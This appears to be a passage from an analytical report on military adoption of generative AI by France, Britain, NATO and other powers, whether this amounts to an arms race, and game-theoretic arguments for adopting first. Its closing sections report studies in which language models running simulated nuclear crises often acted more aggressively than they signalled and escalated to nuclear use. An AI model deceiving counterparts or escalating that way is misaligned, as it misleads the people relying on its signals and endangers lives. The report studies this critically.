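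The reviewers wrote that the United States was changing its security priorities, with more attention to the Indo-Pacific and its own territory, and that Britain's old assumptions about global power were no longer certain. Being able to change models is an inexpensive precaution against this, but it will be worth little unless the forces have an alternative tested and running before a crisis begins.

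This evidence puts Britain at least at the trial level, and probably at general access for office work. A rule that staff must check AI output implies that staff are using it, and voluntary use that headquarters does not track is typical of general access. A count of the people with access would show which level applies. Operational use through Cobalt is possible, but confirming it would require evidence that Cobalt uses a generative model and has been used in a real operation. The targeting web would put Britain at system integration if engineers built a language model into it, but they have not publicly said that they will.

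### France's agency and its assistant

France has organised its military AI around a single agency, the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD), which reports directly to the defence minister. A decree of 23 April 2024 created the agency with effect from 1 May, according to a defence ministry instruction (Ministère des Armées, 2024). By October 2024 it was about to hire its hundredth engineer, ahead of schedule, and it later aimed to recruit 300 people by the end of 2026, according to a text republished by AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans.

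The agency does much of its own engineering. In one job notice, AMIAD describes projects in weapons, operations, intelligence, command, support and administration, and places the post in a team that adapts generative and other models to text, speech, images and video. In another, it sought an engineer to start in November 2025 and build AI agents. Job notices are better evidence of intentions than of results, but they are stronger evidence than speeches because the ministry has to pay whoever it hires.

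France gave its defence ministry staff a generative assistant almost a year before the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil. The Ministère des Armées (2025) announced in February 2025 that it had been offering the platform GenIAl.intradef to all its civilian and military staff since the start of the year. (Intradef is the ministry's internal network.) Staff had already tried it for several months, and the ministry was opening it to the services and directorates in stages.

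At its launch the platform could answer questions, help draft text, summarise and translate documents, transcribe recordings and extract text from images. The ministry's administrative secretariat built it with the defence staff and the procurement agency. Engineers adapted the chatbot to the ministry's vocabulary, which is useful because the ministry uses many abbreviations. The ministry called the platform "sovereign" but didn't name the underlying model, which could be French or an adapted open-weight model from elsewhere.

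Olivier Aguillon, who runs an AI laboratory for command at the defence staff, hoped that officers would spend the time they saved on the stages of staff work that need the most thought. Hegseth, by contrast, mostly wanted speed. Whether Aguillon's hope comes true depends on the officers' superiors, who may well respond to faster staff work by asking for more of it. Aguillon also wanted an AI "in our image", one that respects French values, which is a reason to want a national model even if foreign suppliers were perfectly reliable.

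Based on the announcement, France has reached general access for everyday work. The service is permanent, it followed a trial, and the ministry intended it for everyone, though the announcement did not include the number of users.

### Mistral and the classified supercomputer

In March 2025, the Ministère des Armées announced plans for a partnership between AMIAD and Mistral. It would include joint research on robotics, automation, models that handle several kinds of data, and models small enough to run inside equipment. The partnership would also turn some of Mistral's work into finished products for the French forces. The ministry gave technological sovereignty as the reason for both efforts.

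The ministry awarded Mistral a firmer deal on 16 December 2025, a three-year framework agreement that AMIAD manages. It announced the agreement on 8 January 2026 without disclosing its value, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The agreement is open to the armed services, the ONERA aerospace laboratory, the navy's hydrographic service and the CEA, France's atomic energy commission.

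The CEA also designs France's nuclear warheads, but its presence on the list is very weak evidence that Mistral's models have a nuclear role. The commission employs thousands of scientists, many on civilian work, and a physicist's use of a model to write code is far removed from the systems that detect an attack or transmit a launch order.

Mistral's models will run on France's own infrastructure, and the ministry will have access to the company's scientists and engineers, according to Defense Mirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems*. Mistral will fine-tune the models on defence data, which makes where they run more important, because a language model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them later. A model tuned on secret reports is therefore secret too, and could not safely run on a commercial server abroad.

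How the forces will use the models is less certain. Army Recognition suggests that soldiers could use them to search maintenance libraries, translate manuals, go through captured documents and summarise intelligence for brigade staffs. The outlet presents these uses as an inference, and they are sensible guesses based on Mistral's products and the breadth of the agreement. Despite the headline about deployment, a framework agreement only sets the terms on which the ministry can place orders and doesn't prove that a brigade has received anything.

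French industry makes bolder claims for AI in command posts. A report by the trade body GICAT, which Theatrum Belli summarised, promotes Artemis.IA, a French data platform, and Anticipe, an assistant from the arms company Thales. The stated goals include cutting a decision cycle from 24 hours to a few minutes and handling a hundred times as much information with the same staff. At a NATO exercise in October 2023, ten operators using Anticipe supposedly rivalled a headquarters of about a thousand people.

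GICAT represents the companies that sell these systems. The comparison between a headquarters of a thousand people and ten people with an assistant means little unless we know which tasks the ten performed and who judged the results. The headquarters also does many things that the ten would not attempt. It is unclear how much of Anticipe is generative. The report warns that generative AI, though useful for writing summaries, can hallucinate.

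All these models need computers that can hold secret data. In October 2024 the Ministère des Armées (2024) announced that it was acquiring Europe's largest classified computing capacity dedicated to AI, a supercomputer known as Asgard. AMIAD can use it to train and run models without sending secret data to a commercial cloud. The money comes from a defence AI budget of €130 million in 2024, which France planned to double by 2030, when its current military spending law ends.

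Asgard also shows the limits of French autonomy, because the ministry bought it from a partnership between Orange, the French telecoms company, and the American firm Hewlett Packard Enterprise. This is a milder dependence than relying on a model in someone else's cloud. A computer in a French building would keep working after a dispute with Washington, but France would have trouble getting spare parts or a replacement. Newer models generally need newer chips, so a long embargo would gradually leave the French forces behind.

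Officials and commentators give several reasons for national control despite its drawbacks. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* cites exposure to foreign jurisdictions and possible security weaknesses. Army Recognition adds freedom of action in a major war, when France might want to do something that an American company or government opposed. The ministry has designated defence AI an essential security interest and says, in a statement republished by AASSDN, that it must control and protect the technology from design to deployment. The designation may also let France set aside ordinary procurement rules, which European Union law allows governments to do to protect such interests.

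The case for keeping data and models on French machines is strong, but France could do that with an American model too, if the company were willing to deliver a copy. The case for using a French developer is more debatable. Mistral's engineers are subject to French law, and the ministry can influence what they work on. But an army that relies on one domestic company has the single-supplier problem that Michael described at the Pentagon. If Mistral fell behind, France would have to choose between an inferior model and the foreign dependence it had tried to avoid.

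The agreement with Mistral doesn't raise France above general access. It may since have led to operational use, particularly in intelligence, where France has a classified computer and engineers to adapt the models, but no public record of an operation confirms this.

### NATO's access to OpenAI

Both countries can also reach American models through NATO. The NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks, gives NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models. The models come through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders who review code, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November 2026, disclosed that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month.

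The 300 billion figure counts the tokens the models read as well as those they write, and agents reread a great deal. If an agent handles 50,000 tokens at each step and takes 100 steps to examine a program, it uses 5 million tokens, so 300 billion would be enough for 60,000 such jobs. "Up to" also means that 300 billion was the peak. It is still far more than a few staff experimenting with the models could use, and good evidence that NATO was running them on a large scale.

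Two weeks earlier, from 2 to 6 November, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn held its annual Crossed Swords exercise. Participants used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight (Fox and Lion, *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence*, 2026). *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI helped them.

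*NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the exercise as training for offensive cyber operations, combined with conventional ones. OpenAI presents Daybreak as a programme for defenders. Both descriptions can be true, since defenders routinely attack their own systems to find weaknesses and an exercise network belongs to the people attacking it. But an agent that can break into a practice network could probably help to break into a real one. Whether an ally may use it that way depends on OpenAI's terms and on whom it decides to vet.

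The best evidence on quality comes from outside NATO. The European Union's cyber agency and its emergency response team used models from several developers, including OpenAI, to look for flaws in 27 software projects. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent as real. That is a low rate of false alarms, but it does not show how many flaws the models missed, and the review covered source code, not software in use.

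The exercise alone would count as a trial. The communications agency's work goes further, because its staff use the models to help protect networks the alliance relies on every day. If they act on the results, as the volume suggests they do, this is operational use in cyber defence. But the use is NATO's, so it doesn't move Britain or France up the scale.

Access through NATO still leaves allies largely dependent on an American supplier. OpenAI can evidently measure how much NATO uses its models, which suggests that the company controls the servers they run on or that NATO reports its use. A NATO contract might be somewhat safer than a national one if Washington quarrelled with a single ally, because cutting off the whole alliance to punish one member would be drastic. The contract would not help in a dispute between Washington and the alliance as a whole. Dylan Browne, who runs the communications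 agency, said that experience with the models would help it "evaluate competing solutions", so NATO may not stay with one supplier either.

France has accepted some of this dependence directly. Zorz reported that its national cyber agency, ANSSI, also has access to OpenAI's models. ANSSI is a civilian body, separate from the armed forces, so this doesn't contradict the defence ministry's policy. But it suggests that French officials are willing to use an American model where they think it would find more flaws than a French one.

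## Whether the five states are in a race

The French defence ministry offered all its staff a generative assistant almost a year before the Pentagon did, and there is no sign that this troubled anyone in Washington. Yet in his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth describes military AI as a race, and at one point as an "AI arms race". If France's lead did not matter to the United States, either the race is with someone else or "race" is the wrong word.

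### What would count as an arms race

An arms race is a rapid military build-up by two or more states, each in response to the others. In 1909, for example, Britain ordered eight new battleships instead of four, largely out of fear of German shipbuilding.

The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a stricter definition in 1979, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applied to AI. Wallace required both states' military spending to grow abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not domestic forces. Military budgets normally grew by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grew by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 or 25. The states also had to be roughly comparable in strength and to shape their policies around each other. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but most require an unusually fast rise.

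Most military buying does not amount to an arms race. An army that replaces its radios because better ones are on sale is modernising. Even if it has a particular enemy in mind, it is not in an arms race if its spending grows at the usual rate.

A security dilemma is a broader idea than an arms race and can arise without a surge in spending. Robert Jervis wrote in a 1978 article, "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", that many of the things a state does to make itself safer "decrease the security of others". Suppose one state gives its headquarters a language model so that it can plan its defence faster. Its neighbour can't tell whether the model is for defence or for a surprise attack, so it feels less safe and gets one too. The first state is then no safer than before, and both headquarters have a new source of mistakes.

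Another political scientist, Charles Glaser, pointed out that a state in a security dilemma is not necessarily making a mistake when it makes a rival less secure. Doing so may deter an attack, and competing can be rational even when the rival is sure to respond. Competing does harm when the rival's response leaves the first state no better off, or worse off.

Companies also race each other, and would do so even if no country had an army. Such a race can still shift power between states. Scharre gives the example of the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia's rose by 7 per cent.

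The race to develop the best model is separate from the race to put models to military use. Scharre said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in late 2025 that a lead of six to twelve months for American laboratories over Chinese ones would mean nothing, because the US military was at least five years behind the frontier in adopting AI. He called it "a contest of adoption". Five years now looks too pessimistic for language models, since GenAI.mil opened about three years after ChatGPT and some defence and intelligence users had Claude in 2024. A lead in models matters more as the delay shrinks, and a six-month lead would matter a good deal if both militaries took up new models within a month.

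### Rivals in the documents

In the Department of War strategy, Hegseth refers repeatedly to rivals but never names China, Russia or any other country. He writes of America's "lead over our adversaries", of "AI-enabled adversaries" and of pushing out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". He attributes the race to "the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. The US Department of the Air Force was scarcely more specific in April 2026. In *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, it promised an advantage over "near-peer adversaries", the usual Pentagon phrase for China and Russia.

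In the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, Congress set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study how adversaries are developing and using advanced AI, including any attempt at artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at any intellectual task), and propose ways to counter it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* described these duties when lawmakers unveiled the compromise text. The committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

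A state in an arms race would want a committee that watches its rival and recommends a response. But this committee's remit is AI "more advanced than any existing" system, so its existence doesn't explain why the Pentagon bought chatbots in 2025.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the threat behind the bill as a whole. That reason is broad enough to justify any military spending, not just spending on language models.

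*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a SIPRI survey, found that writers in Chinese technical journals closely follow American advances in generative AI, swarms and robotics. Chinese experts are pursuing similar capabilities, even as some of them warn that AI could intensify arms races. Each side is therefore watching the other, but researchers everywhere cite the leading work in their field, and much of the leading work on generative AI has been American. A PLA document that justified buying a model by pointing to an American one would be far stronger evidence of a race. The tenders that outsiders have described mostly state which product the buyer wants and what it should do.

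The United States' rivals figure even less in the reasons given by France, Britain and Russia. France's main stated reason is sovereignty, and the British reviewers drew on lessons from Ukraine. In Russia, however, Shcherbinin said the adversary was already using groups of AI agents to find weaknesses in computer systems, which at least sounds like a reason to respond.

### What sets the pace

Hegseth's deadline for new models is 30 days after an American company releases them to the public. If the Pentagon were racing China, one would expect its deadlines to depend on what China had deployed. Emil Michael said in January 2026 that the department "will match the velocity of America's AI industry", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In June he described the growth of GenAI.mil as catching up with "what's basic in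 the commercial world", as The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported. He blamed the low initial use on internal problems, as staff did not know where to find the tool or what the rules were.

The PLA's buying has followed product launches too, with DeepSeek appearing in its tenders within weeks of the R1 release.

The five states adopted generative AI at around the same time, which proves little about whether they are in an arms race. A race could produce that timing, but so could useful software becoming available to all of them. A case in which one state changed course because of another's actions would help distinguish the two explanations.

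Chips are the clearest such case. After the United States banned exports of the best AI chips to China in 2022, Chinese military researchers turned to distillation, and PLA buyers may have begun to favour contractors who claim to use only Chinese chips. American researchers now cite the PLA's continuing demand for Nvidia hardware as a reason for restrictions. This resembles the security dilemma Jervis described, because a ban meant to make the United States safer gave China a reason to build a supply that Washington can't cut off. But the contest is mostly over the means of developing and running models, and is much weaker evidence of a race to put them into headquarters.

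It is also harder for a state to react to a rival's software than to its ships. Scharre notes that AI systems can't easily be counted, whereas the British and Germans could count each other's battleships. Armies have to rely on speeches, tenders and journal articles, all of which contain exaggeration. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Haydn Belfield and a co-author warn that the result is what Glaser calls "suboptimal arming", a build-up that doesn't suit the state's real situation. They argue that nuclear history shows how overblown fears of a rival's arms can be. In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was ahead.

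Researchers at Tsinghua University were more hopeful in a 2018 report that Saalman discusses. They argued that better reconnaissance with AI could give mistrustful governments more credible information about each other. That may be true of missile silos, but satellite images can't show which AI model a server is running.

### The money

Judged by total spending, the United States looks at first like a state in one of Wallace's arms races. Trump requested $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, about 44 per cent more than the year before. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, says this would be the largest increase since the Korean War if enacted. The part of the request that goes through the ordinary yearly budget process rose by 28 per cent, according to the White House's *Rebuilding Our Military* (2026).

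The other $350 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. By June, senior Republicans on the spending committees had voiced doubts about that plan. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into the regular budget, according to the committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The committee called the bill's total a record after inflation, but also put it at only 3.22 per cent of national output, well below the Cold War average.

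Most of the new technology money is for drones. The Department of War requests $102.5 billion for technology and autonomy in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), of which $53.6 billion is for autonomy, drone platforms and moving supplies under attack, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year, which Breaking Defense (2026) calculated as an increase of 24,070 per cent. Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion is in the base budget. The Next Web compares the request with the previous year's $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy across the department. That is still a fourfold rise, but drones mainly need navigation and target recognition, which language models don't provide.

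For AI specifically, the request includes the nearly $30 billion for computing infrastructure, $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million for Hegseth's projects. These total about $33 billion, a little over 2 per cent of the department's $1.45 trillion. Scharre's 2021 article used a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for AI research in fiscal 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the department's budget. The share has roughly tripled, although the two totals don't cover the same things and the computers would run detectors and simulations as well as language models.

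The AI money was also among the least certain. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reported that one $4.2 billion programme, probably part of the computing total, had received no money in the previous two years and depended entirely on budget reconciliation.

No other member of the P5 has published anything comparable. France plans to double its €130 million defence AI budget between 2024 and 2030, which means growth of about 12 per cent a year. That rate would pass Wallace's threshold if it applied to the whole defence budget, but AI is a small part of that budget. The Pentagon's AI request is roughly a hundred times France's planned AI spending for 2030. Britain has set aside £100 million for rapid AI delivery.

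China and Russia publish no total for spending on military AI. China's announced defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent in each year from 2023 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation. That is faster than Wallace's normal rate but too slow to count as an arms race. China's true spending is probably higher, and most of the PLA's published requests for AI were small. Russia's spending has risen sharply since 2022, but its war in Ukraine is enough to explain the increase.

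Deployments have risen in all five states, but only the United States has publicly proposed a surge in spending, and an arms race requires at least two participants. Chinese secrecy could be hiding a similar surge, but this has not been established.

### The case against the word, before and after ChatGPT

People were arguing about this before language models were widely used. In a 2019 debate, presidential candidate Andrew Yang said the United States was potentially losing "the AI arms race to China", and Foreign Policy (2019) published a reply disputing the label. Heather Roff, whom Scharre quotes, wrote that the arms-race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre agreed, arguing that AI is more like electricity, which armies and civilians both use, than a weapon. He added that military spending on AI was tiny and that most private investment had nothing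 to do with weapons.

The comparison with electricity still suits GenAI.mil, which staff use to write job descriptions and summarise meetings. It is less convincing for a language model used inside Maven during a war, because the model was then part of a system for finding and striking targets, though outsiders do not know what it did there.

Scharre's spending argument has held up less well. In the 80,000 Hours interview he again said this was "clearly not an arms race", citing a Bloomberg figure of about 1 per cent and saying the Pentagon's real priority was the F-35 fighter. By his own account the figure was a couple of years old, and it may well be the 2020 estimate rounded up. The 2027 request for AI is more than twice the $14 billion that the Senate committee's bill provides for the F-35. The request may not be granted in full, but it is no longer plausible that AI is an afterthought.

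Scharre's warning about perceptions has held up best. In Foreign Affairs (2019), he argued that the real danger was that belief in a race would make everyone rush out unsafe systems. Almost two months before the war with Iran began, Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". His list of obstacles to clear away includes "test and evaluation and certification", which is worded so loosely that it could mean speeding up the tests or skipping them. Officials who believe they are in a race will behave this way even if China is not racing.

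Other researchers think the nuclear comparison is apt. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) suggest that one could replace "nuclear weapons" with "AI" in a history of the Cold War and see a similar story unfolding. They also give the best reason to doubt the comparison, which is that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies drive AI. A missile factory stops production when the government stops ordering missiles, but OpenAI would release its next model even without government orders. Fujimoto and Benz are mostly warning about what could happen, though, and low spending in the past can't refute that warning.

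Scharre also accepts a looser meaning of "arms race". Biologists use the term for predators and prey that keep adapting to each other, and armies could similarly race to make decisions faster, without unusual spending. American officials, French arms makers and Chinese researchers all advertise how much time their systems save. So far these are mostly boasts, and none is evidence that one side sped up because another had.

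Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also objects that a contest isn't clearly an arms race if going fast may not benefit even a selfish competitor. In The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, finds "race" hard to apply because American and Chinese goals for AI are so different. Chan's point applies more to the civilian economy than to the two armies, which both want to find targets and plan operations faster.

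### Suppliers, office work and elections

Companies that sell military AI benefit when governments see adopting it as urgent. Lackey (2026), who works for the AI software company Onebrief, argues in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* for a dedicated budget line for AI software, and discloses the conflict of interest. Defence technology companies have attracted a lot of private investment but still receive less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's contract money, so their investors are waiting for returns.

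Lackey reports that commands mostly buy AI software from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, which the war with Iran had drained. The White House's request to Congress in June for $87.6 billion in emergency money had no line for AI software; the closest was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". The US government would be unlikely to make language models compete with pilots' flying hours for money if it thought it was in an arms race over them. It does seem determined to protect spending on drones. Freedberg (2026) reports in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* that Michael said the Pentagon might give up some "exquisite weapons" to pay for cheap autonomous ones if reconciliation failed.

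Most of the users were probably given generative AI to make office work more efficient. Hegseth spoke of "boundless opportunities to increase efficiency" when he promoted GenAI.mil. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, note Michael's view that the department had used too little AI in the past. The department also justifies its request for computing infrastructure partly on grounds of thrift, calling its habit of buying chips piecemeal "operationally inefficient". Banks and insurers, which have no military rivals, bought chatbots for the same reasons. Efficiency also explains the French assistant and the Russian model for headquarters paperwork, but it explains little about AI in targeting.

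Elections may also explain changes in American policy. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that replaced one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from governance first to speed first, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that it revoked some of Biden's restrictions. The simplest explanation is that there was a new president. Competition with China may also have played a part, since DeepSeek released R1 in the month Trump took office. But Hegseth's strategy also credits Trump's first term with America's lead and bars models with "ideological 'tuning'", and neither point concerns the PLA.

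Domestic pressure can be as dangerous as competition with a foreign rival. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, was behind schedule when its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a known aerodynamic problem. The problem caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme manager admitted that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than finishing the tests.

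Rivalry may still be a motive. But suppliers and politicians know that citing China is persuasive in Washington, so a document that cites adversaries may be better evidence of what wins funding than of why the Pentagon wanted the software.

### Which pairs of states

Of the ten possible pairs among the five states, only the United States and China come close to a race. Their contest over chips and model development can fairly be called one, because each government has acted against the other and the other has responded. "Security dilemma" better describes their military use of AI. Each military studies the other and wants similar tools, but nobody has shown that either times its deployments by the other's. A surge in Chinese spending on military AI or American purchases aimed at a particular PLA system would change this judgement.

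The United States and Russia are too unequal to be in a race. Shcherbinin measures Russian software against Palantir's, but there is no sign that Russia's progress affects how fast the Pentagon moves. Britain and France are rearming largely because of Russia, but they are adopting language models to speed up staff work, not to match a Russian one. The case that either country is racing China is even weaker.

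Britain and France worry about depending on American models and losing access to them, not about their American ally using better models to attack them. Russia and China are closer to customer and supplier than to competitors, since Russian developers build on the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek.

Russia is in a real race with Ukraine over drones. Each side studies the other's captured drones and changes its own within months. But Ukraine isn't one of the five, and most of those drones don't need a language model.

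## The argument for adopting before an adversary does

A state doesn't have to be in an arms race to have a reason to hurry. Even if China pays no attention to when the Pentagon deploys its models, the United States might still gain by building generative AI into its forces before China does. The argument for this has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Integrating generative AI brings a military advantage.
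2. A state that adopts late can't easily recover the lost ground.
3. The adversary is integrating the technology, or soon will.
4. Unreliable systems do less harm than being behind.
5. Nobody can verify that an adversary is holding back.
6. Therefore a state should integrate first.

The plainest official statement of this view is in Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026, the Department of War's AI strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.) Hegseth doesn't say how anyone measured either risk. He concluded that barriers in areas such as testing and contracting are "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

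### Getting ahead and catching up

Maven provides some of the best evidence that military AI brings an advantage. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it for targeting with only 20 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that they performed about as well as a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. But networks and sensors also improved in many ways between the two. Maven also owes much of its speed to computer vision and to having the data in one place, so the comparison supports buying Maven more than it supports adding a language model to it.

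Supporters can reply that headquarters work is mostly reading and writing, which is what language models do. Transportation Command's morning summary, for example, went from taking hours to taking seconds. The argument is fair for logistics, but in planning or crisis advice, saving time only helps if the advice is good.

Hegseth's case that latecomers stay behind rests mostly on data and practice. He lists two decades of combat data "that no other military can replicate" among America's strengths, and he wants officials to treat adoption rates as decisive. The data are an odd reason for the United States to rush, because if no one can copy them, the Pentagon will still have them after another year of testing its models.

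A latecomer can easily catch up on models, because it can buy or download the current one. Hegseth says the department can't work with models that are "months or years old". An army that started in 2024 needs the 2026 model as much as one that starts in 2026. Sorting the data, training staff and changing procedures take longer. The Pentagon needed about six months just to replace one supplier's model with others. This is a good reason to start early, but a state can do most of that work in trials, without using a model in live operations.

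Few people doubt that China and Russia want these systems. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* attributes the Pentagon's urgency to the strategic risk of delay now that adversaries are adopting AI too. Their progress is much less certain. The public evidence on China shows trials and many intentions, and most of what Russia has disclosed is paperwork. A planner can reply that an adversary would keep its most advanced work secret, and that waiting for proof could mean waiting too long. How seriously to take this argument depends on what a state loses by holding back and what it gains if its rival also holds back.

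### Two payoff tables

Suppose two states must each decide whether to adopt generative AI or restrain themselves, without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one state, and the other state faces the same numbers.

| | Rival restrains | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3 | 1 |
| State adopts | 4 | 2 |

A state does one point better by adopting, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival adopts. Both states therefore adopt and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had shown restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better information doesn't help, and the argument doesn't depend on the adversary adopting, because a state that knew its rival was showing restraint would still adopt.

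A state might consider the models so unreliable that it would rather have no lead than one that depends on them, perhaps because one misread report could start a war. Being the only side without them would still be its worst outcome.

| | Rival restrains | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 1 |
| State adopts | 3 | 2 |

The best choice now depends on the rival. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. The expected scores are:

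- Restraining: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- Adopting: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is better than adopting when 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, which is true when p is above one half. If p is 0.7, restraint scores 3.1 and adopting scores 2.7. If p is 0.3, restraint scores 1.9 and adopting scores 2.3.

If restraining alone scored −1 instead of 1, the threshold for p would rise to three-quarters. A government that thinks falling behind would be a disaster will therefore want much stronger evidence before it holds back.

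Hegseth's sentence could be true in the second table without "integrate first" following from it. He compares the harm from unreliable models with the harm of being behind, but a state isn't behind if its rival is also holding back. In that case, it should compare the harm from unreliable models with the benefit of a lead. That harm could easily be greater than the benefit of a lead but less than the harm of being behind. If so, a state should hurry only if it thinks its rival probably will too.

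This gives each state a reason to convince the other that it will show restraint, but a promise is weak evidence because a state that secretly adopts also gains from its rival's restraint, scoring 3 instead of 2. Threatening talk is easier to believe. When a defence secretary announces that "speed wins", foreign governments have good reason to lower their estimate of p.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) gives a rough idea of how communication and time affect such games. Four language models played repeated games that could end in war, and 65 per cent of the ordinary games did. Letting the players communicate reduced the number of wars, and for GPT-5 Mini the share fell by 45 percentage points. But when the players knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war, including those played by Anthropic's Sonnet, the least warlike of the four. Models aren't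 governments, and their training data probably includes a lot of game theory. Still, the effect of a last round is familiar, since players have less to gain from cooperating when no rounds will follow. Officials who believe that whoever gets ahead in AI will stay ahead for good have much the same reason to stop cooperating.

The tables also treat adoption as a single choice, but a state can adopt for one task and not for another. A model that fills in travel forms is very unlikely to cause a war, so a state has little reason to wait for its rival's decision before adopting one. The second table fits crisis advice better, if models are unreliable at giving it.

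### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in charge of invented nuclear powers. The two countries in each game loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and the other a much bigger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

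On every turn a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 actions to choose from, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and it notified only the side that had made the move.

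Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. In the nine games with no deadline apart from a 40-turn maximum, GPT-5.2 was so cautious that it lost all four it played against other models. In the twelve games with a deadline, it won six out of eight. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, then lost four out of six with one.

In one game GPT-5.2 had built a reputation for restraint. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. Gemini classed the threat as a bluff and forecast another conventional attack. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned them into all-out nuclear war.

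These results don't fit well with the idea that adopting a model is an advantage in itself. A headquarters that had tested the three models in open-ended crises would have picked Claude, then lost most of its games once there was a deadline. One that had picked GPT-5.2 for its caution would have had a worse surprise. Newer versions have since replaced all three models, as Payne expected, and they may not behave the same way. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, the Pentagon would face this problem with every new release.

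Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but when it took more serious actions, it went further than it had signalled in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Two governments taking advice from models like this would have less reason to believe each other's reassurances.

None of the models chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. This is partly because the rules penalised concessions. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a big enough lead won the game. Some scenarios added pressure to escalate, and in one the players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive. But the rules don't fully explain the models' behaviour, because when GPT-5.2 played itself in an open-ended crisis, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

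### Signals or strikes

Press coverage of the study is inconsistent about what its most quoted number measures. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* first reports that the models "launched nuclear strikes" in 95 per cent of the scenarios. A few lines later, it uses the same figure for "nuclear signalling", which covers steps such as alerts and announcements.

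The confusion starts in Payne's paper, which gives 95 per cent in one passage as the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signalling and in another as the share with "tactical nuclear use". In both passages, the figure probably means 20 games out of 21.

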